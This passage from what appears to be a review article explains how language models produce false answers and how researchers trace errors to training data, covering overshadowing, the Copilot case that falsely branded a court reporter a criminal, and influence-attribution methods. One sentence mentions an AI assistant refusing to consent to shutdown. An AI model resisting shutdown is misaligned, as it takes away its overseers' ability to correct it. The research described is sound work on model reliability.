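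If we assume for simplicity that fragments turn up in prompts independently, the scores for an output add up. A model then makes an error when the associations with a false answer outweigh those with the right one. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with OLMo-7B, which had to complete a name starting with "El" for a successful singer born in New York. The right answer was Elvis Crespo. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made "Elton John" more likely, because John wrote songs for that film. The sentence gives no reason to think that the singer is John, but it contains words that often appear near his name.

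Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the program estimates the scores from 512 variants of the original. It makes these by masking random tokens and replacing each with one that the model represents similarly, such as "decades" for "years". A prompt of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsequences, so the program uses beam search. It scores each single token and keeps the best 20, then repeatedly tries adding every remaining token to each of those it kept and again keeps the best 20. For 30 tokens this means computing at most 8,730 scores, though it can miss the best combination.

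To test the triggers on prompts from HALoGEN, the researchers kept only the chosen half of each prompt and replaced the rest in four ways, ranging from random tokens to new sentences written by ChatGPT. On Llama-70B, the original false output reappeared in 46.5% of answers on average, compared with 19.8% for the best competing method, which picks the tokens that the model's attention mechanism weights most heavily. On OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%.

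This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it searches for fragments that reproduce an error across many prompts, which is also what the test measures, while the competing methods try to explain one answer to one prompt. The results also varied by task. Errors involving numbers returned 86.8% of the time on Llama-70B, but the attention method reached 58.4% on them, perhaps because a number can easily recur by chance. Still, an average of 46.5% is hard to explain unless parts of the prompts were triggering many of the errors.

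### From the prompt to the corpus

A trigger found this way is part of the prompt. To test whether the association came from training, Sun and colleagues divided OLMo-7B's public corpus into about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens. For each trigger, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false output. These shares correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error in OLMo's answers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

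That is a strong correlation, but it doesn't prove that those documents caused the errors. Some outputs, such as the number 4, appear in many long documents and in many answers regardless of the trigger, and this alone would produce some correlation. The association score corrects for this by dividing by the output's overall frequency, but the comparison with the corpus does not. The trigger and the output could also be thousands of tokens apart in a document, in unrelated passages. Nobody removed the documents and retrained the model to test for causation. For the Adam answer, outsiders can't even calculate the correlation, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's training data.

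Sun and colleagues offer a reason to expect a causal link. In a simplified mathematical model of training, the push to correct an association is limited by the trigger's frequency multiplied by the size of the model's error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 texts and the model's prediction after it is off by 0.1, while another appears in 1 in a million and the prediction is off by 0.9. The products are 0.0001 and 0.0000009, so training could push about 110 times harder on the common association, even though the model is far more wrong about the rare one.

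### Popular facts that overshadow rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by controlling how often each fact appears in training. Knowledge overshadowing happens when two facts share much of their wording and the model gives the popular fact's answer to a question about the rarer one. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it named Kaplan, an author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. The error resembles GPT-4o's answer about Adam, but here the trigger was part of a title instead of part of an address.

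An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuned five models and found that errors increased with the imbalance between the facts. For the 2025 paper, the researchers also trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so that they knew exactly how often each pattern occurred. They paired a popular pattern with a rarer one that shared most of its tokens but ended differently. After training, they gave the model the beginning of the rarer pattern and measured how often it produced the popular ending. The relative error rate $R$ is this frequency divided by how often the model completed the popular pattern correctly.

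If the popular pattern appears $m$ times and the rare one $n$ times, the relative popularity is $P = m/n$. The researchers tried ratios from 2 to 100 and found that

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $P_c = 1$, and natural logarithms, a ratio of 5 gives a rate of about 0.32 and a ratio of 25 gives 0.64. Every fivefold increase in the ratio adds the same amount.

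The error rate also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the words that distinguish the rare fact. GPT-4o showed a similar effect with Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When a short question said that the cat was dead when it went in, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding it alive. When a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", GPT-4o answered 50%, the right answer for the famous version.

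Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The curves fitted to random tokens predicted the error rates in these new tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%. That is surprisingly accurate for such different data. However, the researchers had set the ratios themselves. Nobody can count every way a real corpus states a fact, and the paper leaves that problem open.

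The paper's one check on a real corpus is much weaker. The researchers put five questions to OLMo-7B and counted related mentions in its training data. Asked for outstanding male nurses, the model named several footballers and a woman. The corpus had 112,177 mentions of the more common combination and 5,124 of the rarer one. Asked for female AI scientists, the model included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the counts were 431 for the more common combination and 0 for the rarer one. The count of zero probably missed some mentions, because the model also named Fei-Fei Li. If it were accurate, the corpus would have contained nothing to overshadow, and this would be an error of missing data.

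### Missing, or only harder to recall?

Interference requires the model to have learned the rarer fact at least partly. Otherwise the error is closer to the birthday case, where the fact was never learned. It can be hard to tell the two apart. GPT-4o may never have learned the link between the arXiv number 1410.3916 and *Memory Networks*, and may have named a famous paper for lack of a better answer. One could test this by giving it the number and a choice of several titles from October 2014. If it reliably chose *Memory Networks*, it would have learned the link.

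Zhang and colleagues have some evidence of this kind, from a method that changes how a model picks its words without retraining it. The method hides a word in the question that the model may be neglecting, such as "African" in "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?" It then calculates

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

for each likely next token $y$, where $X$ is the full question and $X'$ is the question without that word. An answer that is equally likely either way scores zero, so the method favours answers that depend on the neglected word. On questions about when invented events took place, it raised Llama-2-7B's exact matches from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method added no facts, so the model must already have had some of the information it had failed to use.

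Newer tests suggest that this is common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared how often models store facts with how often they can recall the stored ones without first reasoning step by step. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the most popular facts and 94.5% of the least popular, but the gap in recall was far larger. The storage gap was much wider for Gemma3-4B, a small model, so missing knowledge explains more of its errors. *HACK* (2025) also found that several models make errors both when they have the relevant knowledge and when they lack it.

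Researchers often conclude that a model needs outside knowledge without testing whether the error would disappear with a different phrasing, instruction or way of choosing the next word. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examined 91 papers on hallucination, of which 15% reached this conclusion. Most of those papers had not run the test.

The effect of model size is less clear. In the overshadowing experiments, larger models made more of these errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to stronger compression of rare patterns into common ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that larger models can recall less-cited scientific papers than smaller models can. It also explains errors by interference, but argues that larger models have more room to keep facts apart. Both results may be right, because the overshadowing experiments used pairs of patterns with nearly identical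 wording, while most papers are easier to tell apart. The Adam error is more like the cases in *Predictable Confabulations*, which suggests that a larger model would be less likely to make it.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested recent models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that could fit either scientist, then a fact that ruled one of them out. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. A model can wrongly choose Einstein by linking him to "special relativity" and missing the "not". With web search off, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors occurred even though the model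 answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

The models also did worse than one might expect on a second test of 500 everyday questions, each of which offered a tempting option that couldn't work. When asked a similar question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

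These results show that models can have the right information and still not use it, but not that frequency in the training data was the reason, because Hu and colleagues couldn't count associations in the models' undisclosed corpora. The paper derives a formula in which the model favors the more frequent association, but it assumes that the details in the prompt don't shift the model towards either candidate, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues say this assumption may fail when the two candidates have often appeared together in training.

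### The court reporter whom Copilot called a criminal

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Tübingen, Germany, typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it handled his articles. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. It also gave his address and telephone number. Bernklau had reported on trials for decades, and according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered.

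Interference is a plausible explanation. Bernklau's name would have appeared beside accounts of crimes in many true articles, while far fewer texts would have stated his job. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) gives this explanation but says only that his articles "must presumably" have been in the training data. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Bernklau suspects the same cause. Nobody has traced the error to the model's training data.

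Retrieval could also explain the error. The video platform alugha has published a translated German television report in which its founder, Bernd Korz, points out that Copilot combines ChatGPT with results from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Copilot may have fetched one of Bernklau's articles and mistaken its author's name for the defendant's. Copilot said that the accused was 54 and had confessed in court, details that seem more likely to come from a particular news report than from a general association between a name and crime. Even then, the article Copilot retrieved could have been entirely accurate.

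The attempts to fix the problem don't show what caused it. After a data protection office contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared for a few days and then returned. Microsoft later added a fixed reply saying that Bernklau was not guilty, which would hide the error whatever its cause. As with bixonimania, asking again without web search would have been a better test, but news coverage has since made that test less useful for Bernklau than for other court reporters. When The Decoder's reporter asked Copilot about him, its answer already included the story of its earlier mistake.

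### Why removing one document would change so little

If interference did cause the accusations, deleting one trial report would leave all the others. Nieman Lab suggests that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name from the articles, but that would delete accurate information about who wrote them. Adding texts that clearly identify him as a reporter might work better, and the overshadowing law roughly explains why.

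Suppose 100 texts support a popular association and two support a rarer one, so the ratio is 50. With the same invented constants as before, the relative error rate is about 0.782. Removing one of the 100 popular texts lowers it to 0.780. Removing 50 lowers it to 0.644, but adding two texts that support the rarer association has the same effect, because either change halves the ratio.

All 102 texts could be true. The imbalance between the two groups explains the error, and no single document causes that imbalance.

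## Tracing 1,592 wrong answers through a whole pretraining corpus

When many documents share the association behind an error, measuring each one's contribution requires scoring every document. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which estimates these scores from a single trained model. They used it to search all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining text for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers.

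### From two gradients to an influence score

A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To score a document against an answer, a program computes one gradient for the loss on the answer and another for the loss on the document. Training on the document moves the weights in the opposite direction to the document's gradient. If the two gradients are similar, this also lowers the loss on the answer, which makes the answer more probable. A simple measure of similarity is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the results.

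The dot product ignores the rest of the corpus. Some weights matter to many other documents, so training would soon reverse a large change to them, while other weights can move freely. The curvature of the total loss captures this difference. It is high for a weight if the loss rises steeply once the weight leaves its trained value. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, correct for curvature:

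$$I(d, a) = \nabla L_a^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_d$$

$\nabla L_a$ is the answer's gradient, $\nabla L_d$ is the document's gradient, and the Hessian $H$ is a table of curvatures for every pair of weights. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ is roughly like dividing by the curvature.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 1, and the answer's gradient is (−1, −4). The correction then reverses the order of these two documents:

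| Document | Gradient | Dot product | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −1) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2/10 + 4/1 = 4.2 |
| B | (−8, 0) | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8/10 + 0 = 0.8 |

Document B has a large gradient on a weight that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains, so it has little lasting effect. A positive score means adding a copy of the document would make the answer more probable, so the document's leave-one-out effect is negative.

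For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of weights, but developers usually stop earlier, and many sets may work equally well. According to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the scores estimate only how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document better while keeping it close to its current weights and predictions. This differs from what would have happened if the document had been absent from the start. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* partly defends the formula by deriving it without the usual assumption that the loss has a simple bowl shape.

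### What TrackStar adds

TrackStar processes each gradient before comparing it with another:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P \, \frac{\nabla L_z}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(d, a) = \frac{G(d) \cdot G(a)}{\lVert G(d) \rVert \, \lVert G(a) \rVert}$$

$V$ is an estimate of each weight's typical squared gradient, taken from the optimizer, the program that updates the weights during training. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$ stops a few weights with very large gradients from dominating the score.

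$P$ is a random projection that compresses the billions of numbers in a gradient to 65,536 random combinations of them, which roughly preserve the dot products. Chang and colleagues could therefore process each passage once and reuse the result for every question, although the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

$R$ approximates the curvature. Earlier methods estimated it from the training passages alone, but TrackStar mixes in an estimate from the questions. In the full-corpus search, the estimate from the questions receives 99% of the weight. This reduces the effect of what the questions have in common, such as the words "is located in the following country". Otherwise, passages that merely resemble the wording of the questions tend to rank highly.

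The division in the score gives every gradient the same length, so only its direction counts. Long passages tend to have large gradients, and without the division they can rank highly for unrelated questions. This step made by far the largest difference in the researchers' tests.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the model

The model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on the English part of C4 twice, about 160 billion tokens each time. The questions were 5,415 unfinished statements about common and rare facts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". The model was weak even for 2024, correctly completing only 32.4% of the statements in the larger collection they came from.

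For each question, Chang and colleagues collected the ten passages that TrackStar ranked as pushing the model most strongly towards the correct answer, called the answer's top *proponents*. They also collected the top ten from each of BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, which searches by meaning. An AI model judged whether each passage supported the answer. To test influence, the researchers again trained the finished model for one extra step on one passage at a time and averaged the rise in the answer's probability.

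| Method | Questions with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model about two and a half times as much. Word order may be one reason for such a gap. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had almost no influence unless words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. A page that states a fact in the opposite order would support the answer without making the model much more likely to produce it.

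The test somewhat favours TrackStar, because a method that compares gradients should be good at predicting the effect of one gradient step. This advantage doesn't guarantee a good result, since a version of TrackStar without the curvature correction or the normalization raised the probability by only 0.04 points.

A more serious limitation is that both the scores and the test use the finished model. If the model learned a fact early in training, its gradients for that fact may be very small by the end, so the passages it learned the fact from may rank low. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason the most common facts had fewer supporting passages among their proponents than moderately common facts did.

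### The wrong answers

The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 questions wrong. For each of these, Chang and colleagues searched for the proponents of the model's wrong answer. If false documents caused most of the errors, many of the proponents should have stated that answer.

For 28.5% of the wrong answers, or about 454, at least one of the ten proponents supported the answer. Supporting passages made up 7.1% of all the proponents, an average of about two and a half for each of the 454 answers.

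Many of the 454 were acceptable answers that the researchers' database didn't list. The model completed "Victoria Park is located in the following country:" with "United Kingdom", while the database had "Australia". Both countries have Victoria Parks, and the top proponent describes an 86-hectare one in the East End of London. The model also called Ricky Gervais an actor where the database had "comedian", and he is both. Another prompt was "City is located in the following country:". The database had "Finland", the model answered "United States", and the top proponent was about Many, a town in Louisiana.

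In all three cases the passage is true and probably influenced the model, but deleting it wouldn't make the question less ambiguous. Chang and colleagues don't say how many of the 454 answers were acceptable, so the share of real errors with a supporting passage is unknown, but it must be lower than 28.5%.

A much larger share of the proponents matched only part of the question or answer, such as one of the two names or a single word from a name. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was often guessing from partial information. Such guesses can also be right. When the researchers traced the correct statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top proponent was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopia. The second was a comment on a song by a third Alemayehu, with "Addis Ababa" in the title. Neither passage mentions Shumye's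 death, but both link the first name with Ethiopia, and a guess based on that link would often be correct.

The answer "English" for "Présent" was actually wrong, and the repeated website notice about available languages ranked third among its proponents. That fits interference, but the ranking alone isn't enough to establish it, because the high rank could also be an artefact of the method. A passage's gradient adds up the effects of all its tokens, so a passage that repeats "English" many times can get a high score even if each repetition is barely relevant.

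The study could have missed some false documents. TrackStar found a supporting passage for only about half of the correct answers, while keyword search found one for 84.5%, so TrackStar probably missed supporting passages for the wrong answers too. Human checkers also found 13 errors among 100 passages that the AI judge had accepted and 11 among 100 that it had rejected. Because the judge rejected most of the proponents of wrong answers, correcting even a low rate of wrong rejections would noticeably raise the 7.1%.

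The choice of questions had the opposite effect, because the researchers included only a limited number that all three of their models got wrong. The corpus is most likely to lack the facts needed to answer those questions, so a random sample of the model's errors would probably have contained more cases of missing data.

### How widely influence spreads

Grosse and colleagues used models with up to 52 billion parameters to study how many documents share the influence on an answer. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of the text sequences they scanned accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query. That top 1% is still many sequences, since 1% of even 5 million is 50,000.

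The individual scores were also small. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, no sequence reached 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 would raise a long answer's probability from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the answers they examined came from the combined effect of many texts. But their queries included an AI assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown, and an unusual factual error could depend on fewer documents.

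Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did include wrong answers. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each, chosen so that each model got half of them wrong. They then scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer and measured how quickly influence fell with rank among the top 500.

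Influence fell at almost the same rate from the highest-ranked document downward for wrong answers as for right ones. It should have fallen more steeply for wrong answers if they usually depended on one misleading document. On logarithmic scales, the average slope for the smaller model was −0.34 for both right and wrong answers. For the larger model, it was −0.32 for right answers and −0.34 for wrong ones. With a slope of −0.34, the 500th document still has about 12% of the influence of the first.

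This is only weak evidence that individual misleading documents didn't cause the errors, because there were just 20 wrong answers per model. The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the pretraining data, so a single misleading page would probably have been left out.

The two models were trained on the same data, but their influence scores for the same prompts were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on average). Even when both gave the same answer about the capital of Belgium, the correlation was only 0.19. A document that ranks highly for one model's error may therefore have little influence on the same error in another model.

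### Comparing an error with its correction

Many passages make a false answer more likely without favouring it over the true one. A page about capital cities, for instance, may raise the probability of every city name. To remove such passages from the ranking, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, subtract a document's influence on the corrected output from its influence on the wrong one:

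$$S^c(d) = S(\text{wrong output}, d) - S(\text{corrected output}, d)$$

In practice, they estimate this difference by training two copies of the model for a few steps, one on corrected outputs and the other on the wrong outputs, which avoids comparing gradients. If a training example has a higher loss under the first copy than under the second, fixing the error has made that example harder to predict, which suggests that the example encouraged the error. They then train a small classifier to recognise other examples like those where the first copy's loss is higher by the most.

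They tested the method on a model that summarises news articles, after planting errors in its fine-tuning data. For example, they replaced "England" with "China" in 2,383 summaries. For each of four such swaps, they gave the method five of the resulting errors. It ranked the planted examples with an average precision of 93%, where 100% would put all of them above everything else. Keyword search scored 13%, and TracIn, an influence method that compares gradients without the curvature correction, scored 3%. Without the comparison with the corrected output, the method's score for one swap fell from 96% to 18%.

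The researchers then used 20 real errors from a model trained on *New York Times* summaries. At first, 18.05% of the model's summaries named a person who didn't appear in the article. This fell to 5.24% after they removed the 50,000 training examples that the method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn only lowered it to 17.86%. This is unusually good evidence that particular training examples caused an error, because removing them made the error much less common.

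But Ladhak and colleagues knew in advance that the data contained many summaries with this fault. They acknowledge that their method assumes the data is faulty, and that removing examples may not help if a model has learned a misleading pattern from accurate ones. For the Victoria Park question, subtracting the influence on "Australia" from the influence on "United Kingdom" would presumably still rank true pages about the London park highly. The method also requires someone to know the correct answer, and it produces a ranking whether or not any document misled the model.

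### Testing the scores by retraining

These studies date from 2022 to 2024, and their models were far weaker than today's. Newer work has focused on whether the scores are accurate. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without sentences about certain facts. For the facts that only the first model learned, they checked whether three influence methods, including TrackStar, ranked the sentences about them highly. Like Ladhak and colleagues, they compared each correct answer with a wrong one.

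At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact for models trained on part of the Common Corpus collection, and 26% for models trained on Wikipedia. With the K-FAC method, 66% of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half, such as Paris but not France. About a fifth were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. TrackStar also uses normalization, to keep long, irrelevant passages out of its rankings.

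The sentences that mention only one half aren't necessarily mistakes. When the researchers removed the sentences about the facts, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for the Common Corpus model and 3.2 for the Wikipedia model. The models seem to have been able to answer many of the questions from other text, perhaps by combining a relation such as "capital of" with a familiar name. Removing true sentences also corrected some errors. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, "Prague" could become the top answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and their search for relevant sentences may have missed some.

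*dattri-LLM* (2026) compares several methods with a leave-one-out reference. In three settings, TrackStar's rankings had correlations of 0.33 to 0.52 with the reference, where 1 would mean the same order. The method Grosse and colleagues used, which approximates the curvature more fully, reached 0.40 to 0.66. Part of TrackStar's disadvantage may come from compressing the gradients. *Bergson* (2026) tested both methods against 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and describes its results for TrackStar as consistent with that compression. Correlations of this size are useful for finding groups of documents to investigate, but the top-ranked document could easily be the wrong one.

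High-ranking documents may also be less important than they look. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers got much better results when they subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, as in contrastive error attribution, and penalised about 2% of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. In that case, whole documents were too large a unit, because most of the text in them was harmless.

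### Why every list has a top entry

*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines tracing an output to training data as finding the part of the data with the greatest effect on the output's probability. Some part always has the greatest effect, even if that effect is tiny, so a program that follows this definition can't report that no document was responsible.

In a large corpus, the highest-scoring document may look exceptional by chance. If the scores of 365 million passages were random, drawn independently from a bell curve, the highest would typically be almost six standard deviations above the average. In a small sample, such a score would seem far too high to be a coincidence.

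When Ruis and colleagues asked the larger Cohere model for the slope of a line through two points, the document ranked most influential out of 5 million was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. This was the only query with a completely unrelated document in first place. They think noise may explain the ranking, but they can't rule out that the page influenced the answer.

A relevant top entry can also be misleading, because it doesn't prove that the attribution method measured influence. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods for image-generating models. Some ranked training pictures only by how similar they looked to the output, without using the model that produced it, and their top choices still seemed plausible.

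Random variation between training runs also makes a document's influence hard to measure. *f-INE* (2025) illustrates this with two suspect training examples. Removing one always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the other raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Their average effects are the same, so neither is clearly more influential. The paper proposes treating influence as a hypothesis test, which allows for a document having no detectable effect.

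To check whether a passage caused a model to give a false birthday, someone with access to the training data could rank the passages for the date the model gave, such as 3 July, and then for dates it didn't give, such as 4 July. If the top passage for 3 July scored no higher than the top passages for the other dates, there would be no reason to think it had caused the error. A much higher score would justify retraining the model without that passage.

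## Invented facts with known sources: what happens when many documents repeat a fact

For a real model, nobody knows in advance which documents an attribution method should find. In October 2026, Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts. The model could have learned those facts only from those documents, so a good method should rank them at the top. The model's answers were correct within the invented world, but training works the same way on invented facts as on falsehoods.

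### From one document per fact to fifty

The main task used 50 invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every number. An AI model wrote short documents about them in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. A document might show that the function f7 returns v7 for −91 and for 648. The test prompt would then be "The output of f7(67) is". The researchers had kept the prompt's wording and range of numbers out of the documents. A second task used invented sorting rules, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to a queue called Birch and all others to one called Cedar.

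The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In another version of the function task, they added one look-alike for every document. A look-alike, such as "The output of g7(34) is v7", copies the wording of the test prompt and ends in the same value but describes a different function.

If 50 documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top 50. Without look-alikes, a random ranking would have a recall of about 0.02.

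| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 50 per fact, plus look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| BM25 keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

TRAK, like TrackStar, compares compressed gradients, and EK-FAC is the method Grosse and colleagues used. None of the gradient-based methods scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules. The models learned the functions better from more documents, averaging 89% accuracy with one document per function and reaching 100% with five or more.

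Repetition is only one reason for the fall in recall. The researchers kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and 4 times when there were fifty. The corpus also grew from 50 documents to 2,500. Standard TRAK compresses each gradient from 130 million numbers to 4,000, which probably makes the documents in a large collection harder to tell apart. With ten documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell from 0.32 to 0.16 when the number of facts rose from 25 to 100.

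Keyword search did well because each function has a unique name. Most real falsehoods have no such label.

### Why the scores missed the documents

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss that these methods use to calculate gradients. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token in a document, then

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}, \qquad L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

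where $L$ is the ordinary loss on that token. The factor $1-p$ is close to zero for any token that the model predicts confidently. Suppose that after training, the model gives "v7" a probability of 0.99 at the point where a document states it, and gives a filler word in the same document a probability of 0.30. The factor is 0.01 for "v7" and 0.70 for the filler word, so the token that carries the fact gets 70 times less weight. The methods then average over all the tokens in the document, typically about 240, which hides the important one even further.

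To fix this, the researchers calculated the gradients from $L_{\text{odds}}$, which removes the factor, and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. They tested both fixes on Grad-Dot, a plain dot product of gradients, using 50 documents per fact and look-alikes. Its recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with the top ten tokens, to 0.35 with the new gradients, and to 1.00 with both. Across all the tasks, using both fixes raised the average recall of six methods, with gains ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for Grad-Dot.

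The repairs didn't work everywhere. On the sorting rules, the best repaired method averaged only 0.55, and TrackStar averaged 0.13 with look-alikes. Standard TRAK still scored 0.07 with 50 documents per fact, because its compression leaves no separate scores for tokens and changing the gradients alone made no difference. So the explanation does not account for the benchmark's sharpest fall, which seems to have more to do with compression.

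The look-alikes drove TRAK's result to zero partly because TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence in that document's tokens. The model had memorised the real documents, so their multiplier was about 0.008, compared with almost 0.2 for the look-alikes. The look-alikes' multiplier was therefore more than 20 times as large, and a look-alike ranked first for every question.

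But the look-alikes may have influenced the model's answer, even though they don't support it. Each one puts the right value after almost the same words as the test prompt, so training on it could easily have made that value more likely. CATT marks a method down for ranking a look-alike highly, whether or not the look-alike had this effect.

### Look-alikes that lack the answer

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used a different kind of look-alike in *DataDignity*. They further trained nine open models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and asked five short questions about each article. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. A method succeeds if it ranks the original article, or a version that preserves its facts, among its top ten documents.

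On plain questions, the best of eleven text-matching methods succeeded 55.7% of the time. A method that combined text similarity with the model's internal activity reached 69.2%. A program trained to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of wrong matches, reached 77.2%. The researchers then disguised the questions in four ways, such as adding irrelevant text or wrapping them in role-play. Averaged over plain and disguised questions, the three figures fell to 37.3%, 42.3% and 52.2%. When the questions were indirect, even the trained program succeeded only 17.7% of the time.

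The gap between 55.7% and 77.2% suggests that ordinary text matching often picks a document that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer. But the trained program had to learn from answers with known sources, which investigators rarely have for an ordinary corpus. The test also measures only support, and according to the paper, a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

If a model trained on an anti-document and repeated the altered fact, the anti-document could well have caused the error. The benchmark would still count only the original article as the correct source.

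### Removing documents and retraining

To test influence, Yu and colleagues used FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of about 1.56 million training examples made from Wikipedia sentences. Its labels identify which examples state each fact. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and picked 50 facts it had learned from this data. Those facts appeared in 11,522 examples. Each method then chose the same number of examples to remove, and the researchers retrained the model several times without them.

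| Examples removed | Share of the fact-stating examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choice, original | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK's choice, log-odds gradients | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, original | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, both repairs | 28% | 46 points |
| Grad-Dot's choice, original | 8% | 7 points |
| Grad-Dot's choice, both repairs | 18% | 23 points |
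| Keyword search's choice | 76% | 15 points |
| All examples that state the facts | 100% | 9 points |

The new gradients clearly helped all three methods find examples that influence the model. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference here.

The last row is more surprising, because removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts, about 230 per fact, lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The labels may be incomplete, and mT5-small may have partly learned some of the facts in pretraining or answered from general patterns. Many of the examples that the gradient-based methods ranked highly seem to help the model learn what kind of answer a question needs, such as the name of a country. Removing the examples EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds by about 14 points, so some of the 46-point drop was not specific to the target facts.

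### When the question is at fault

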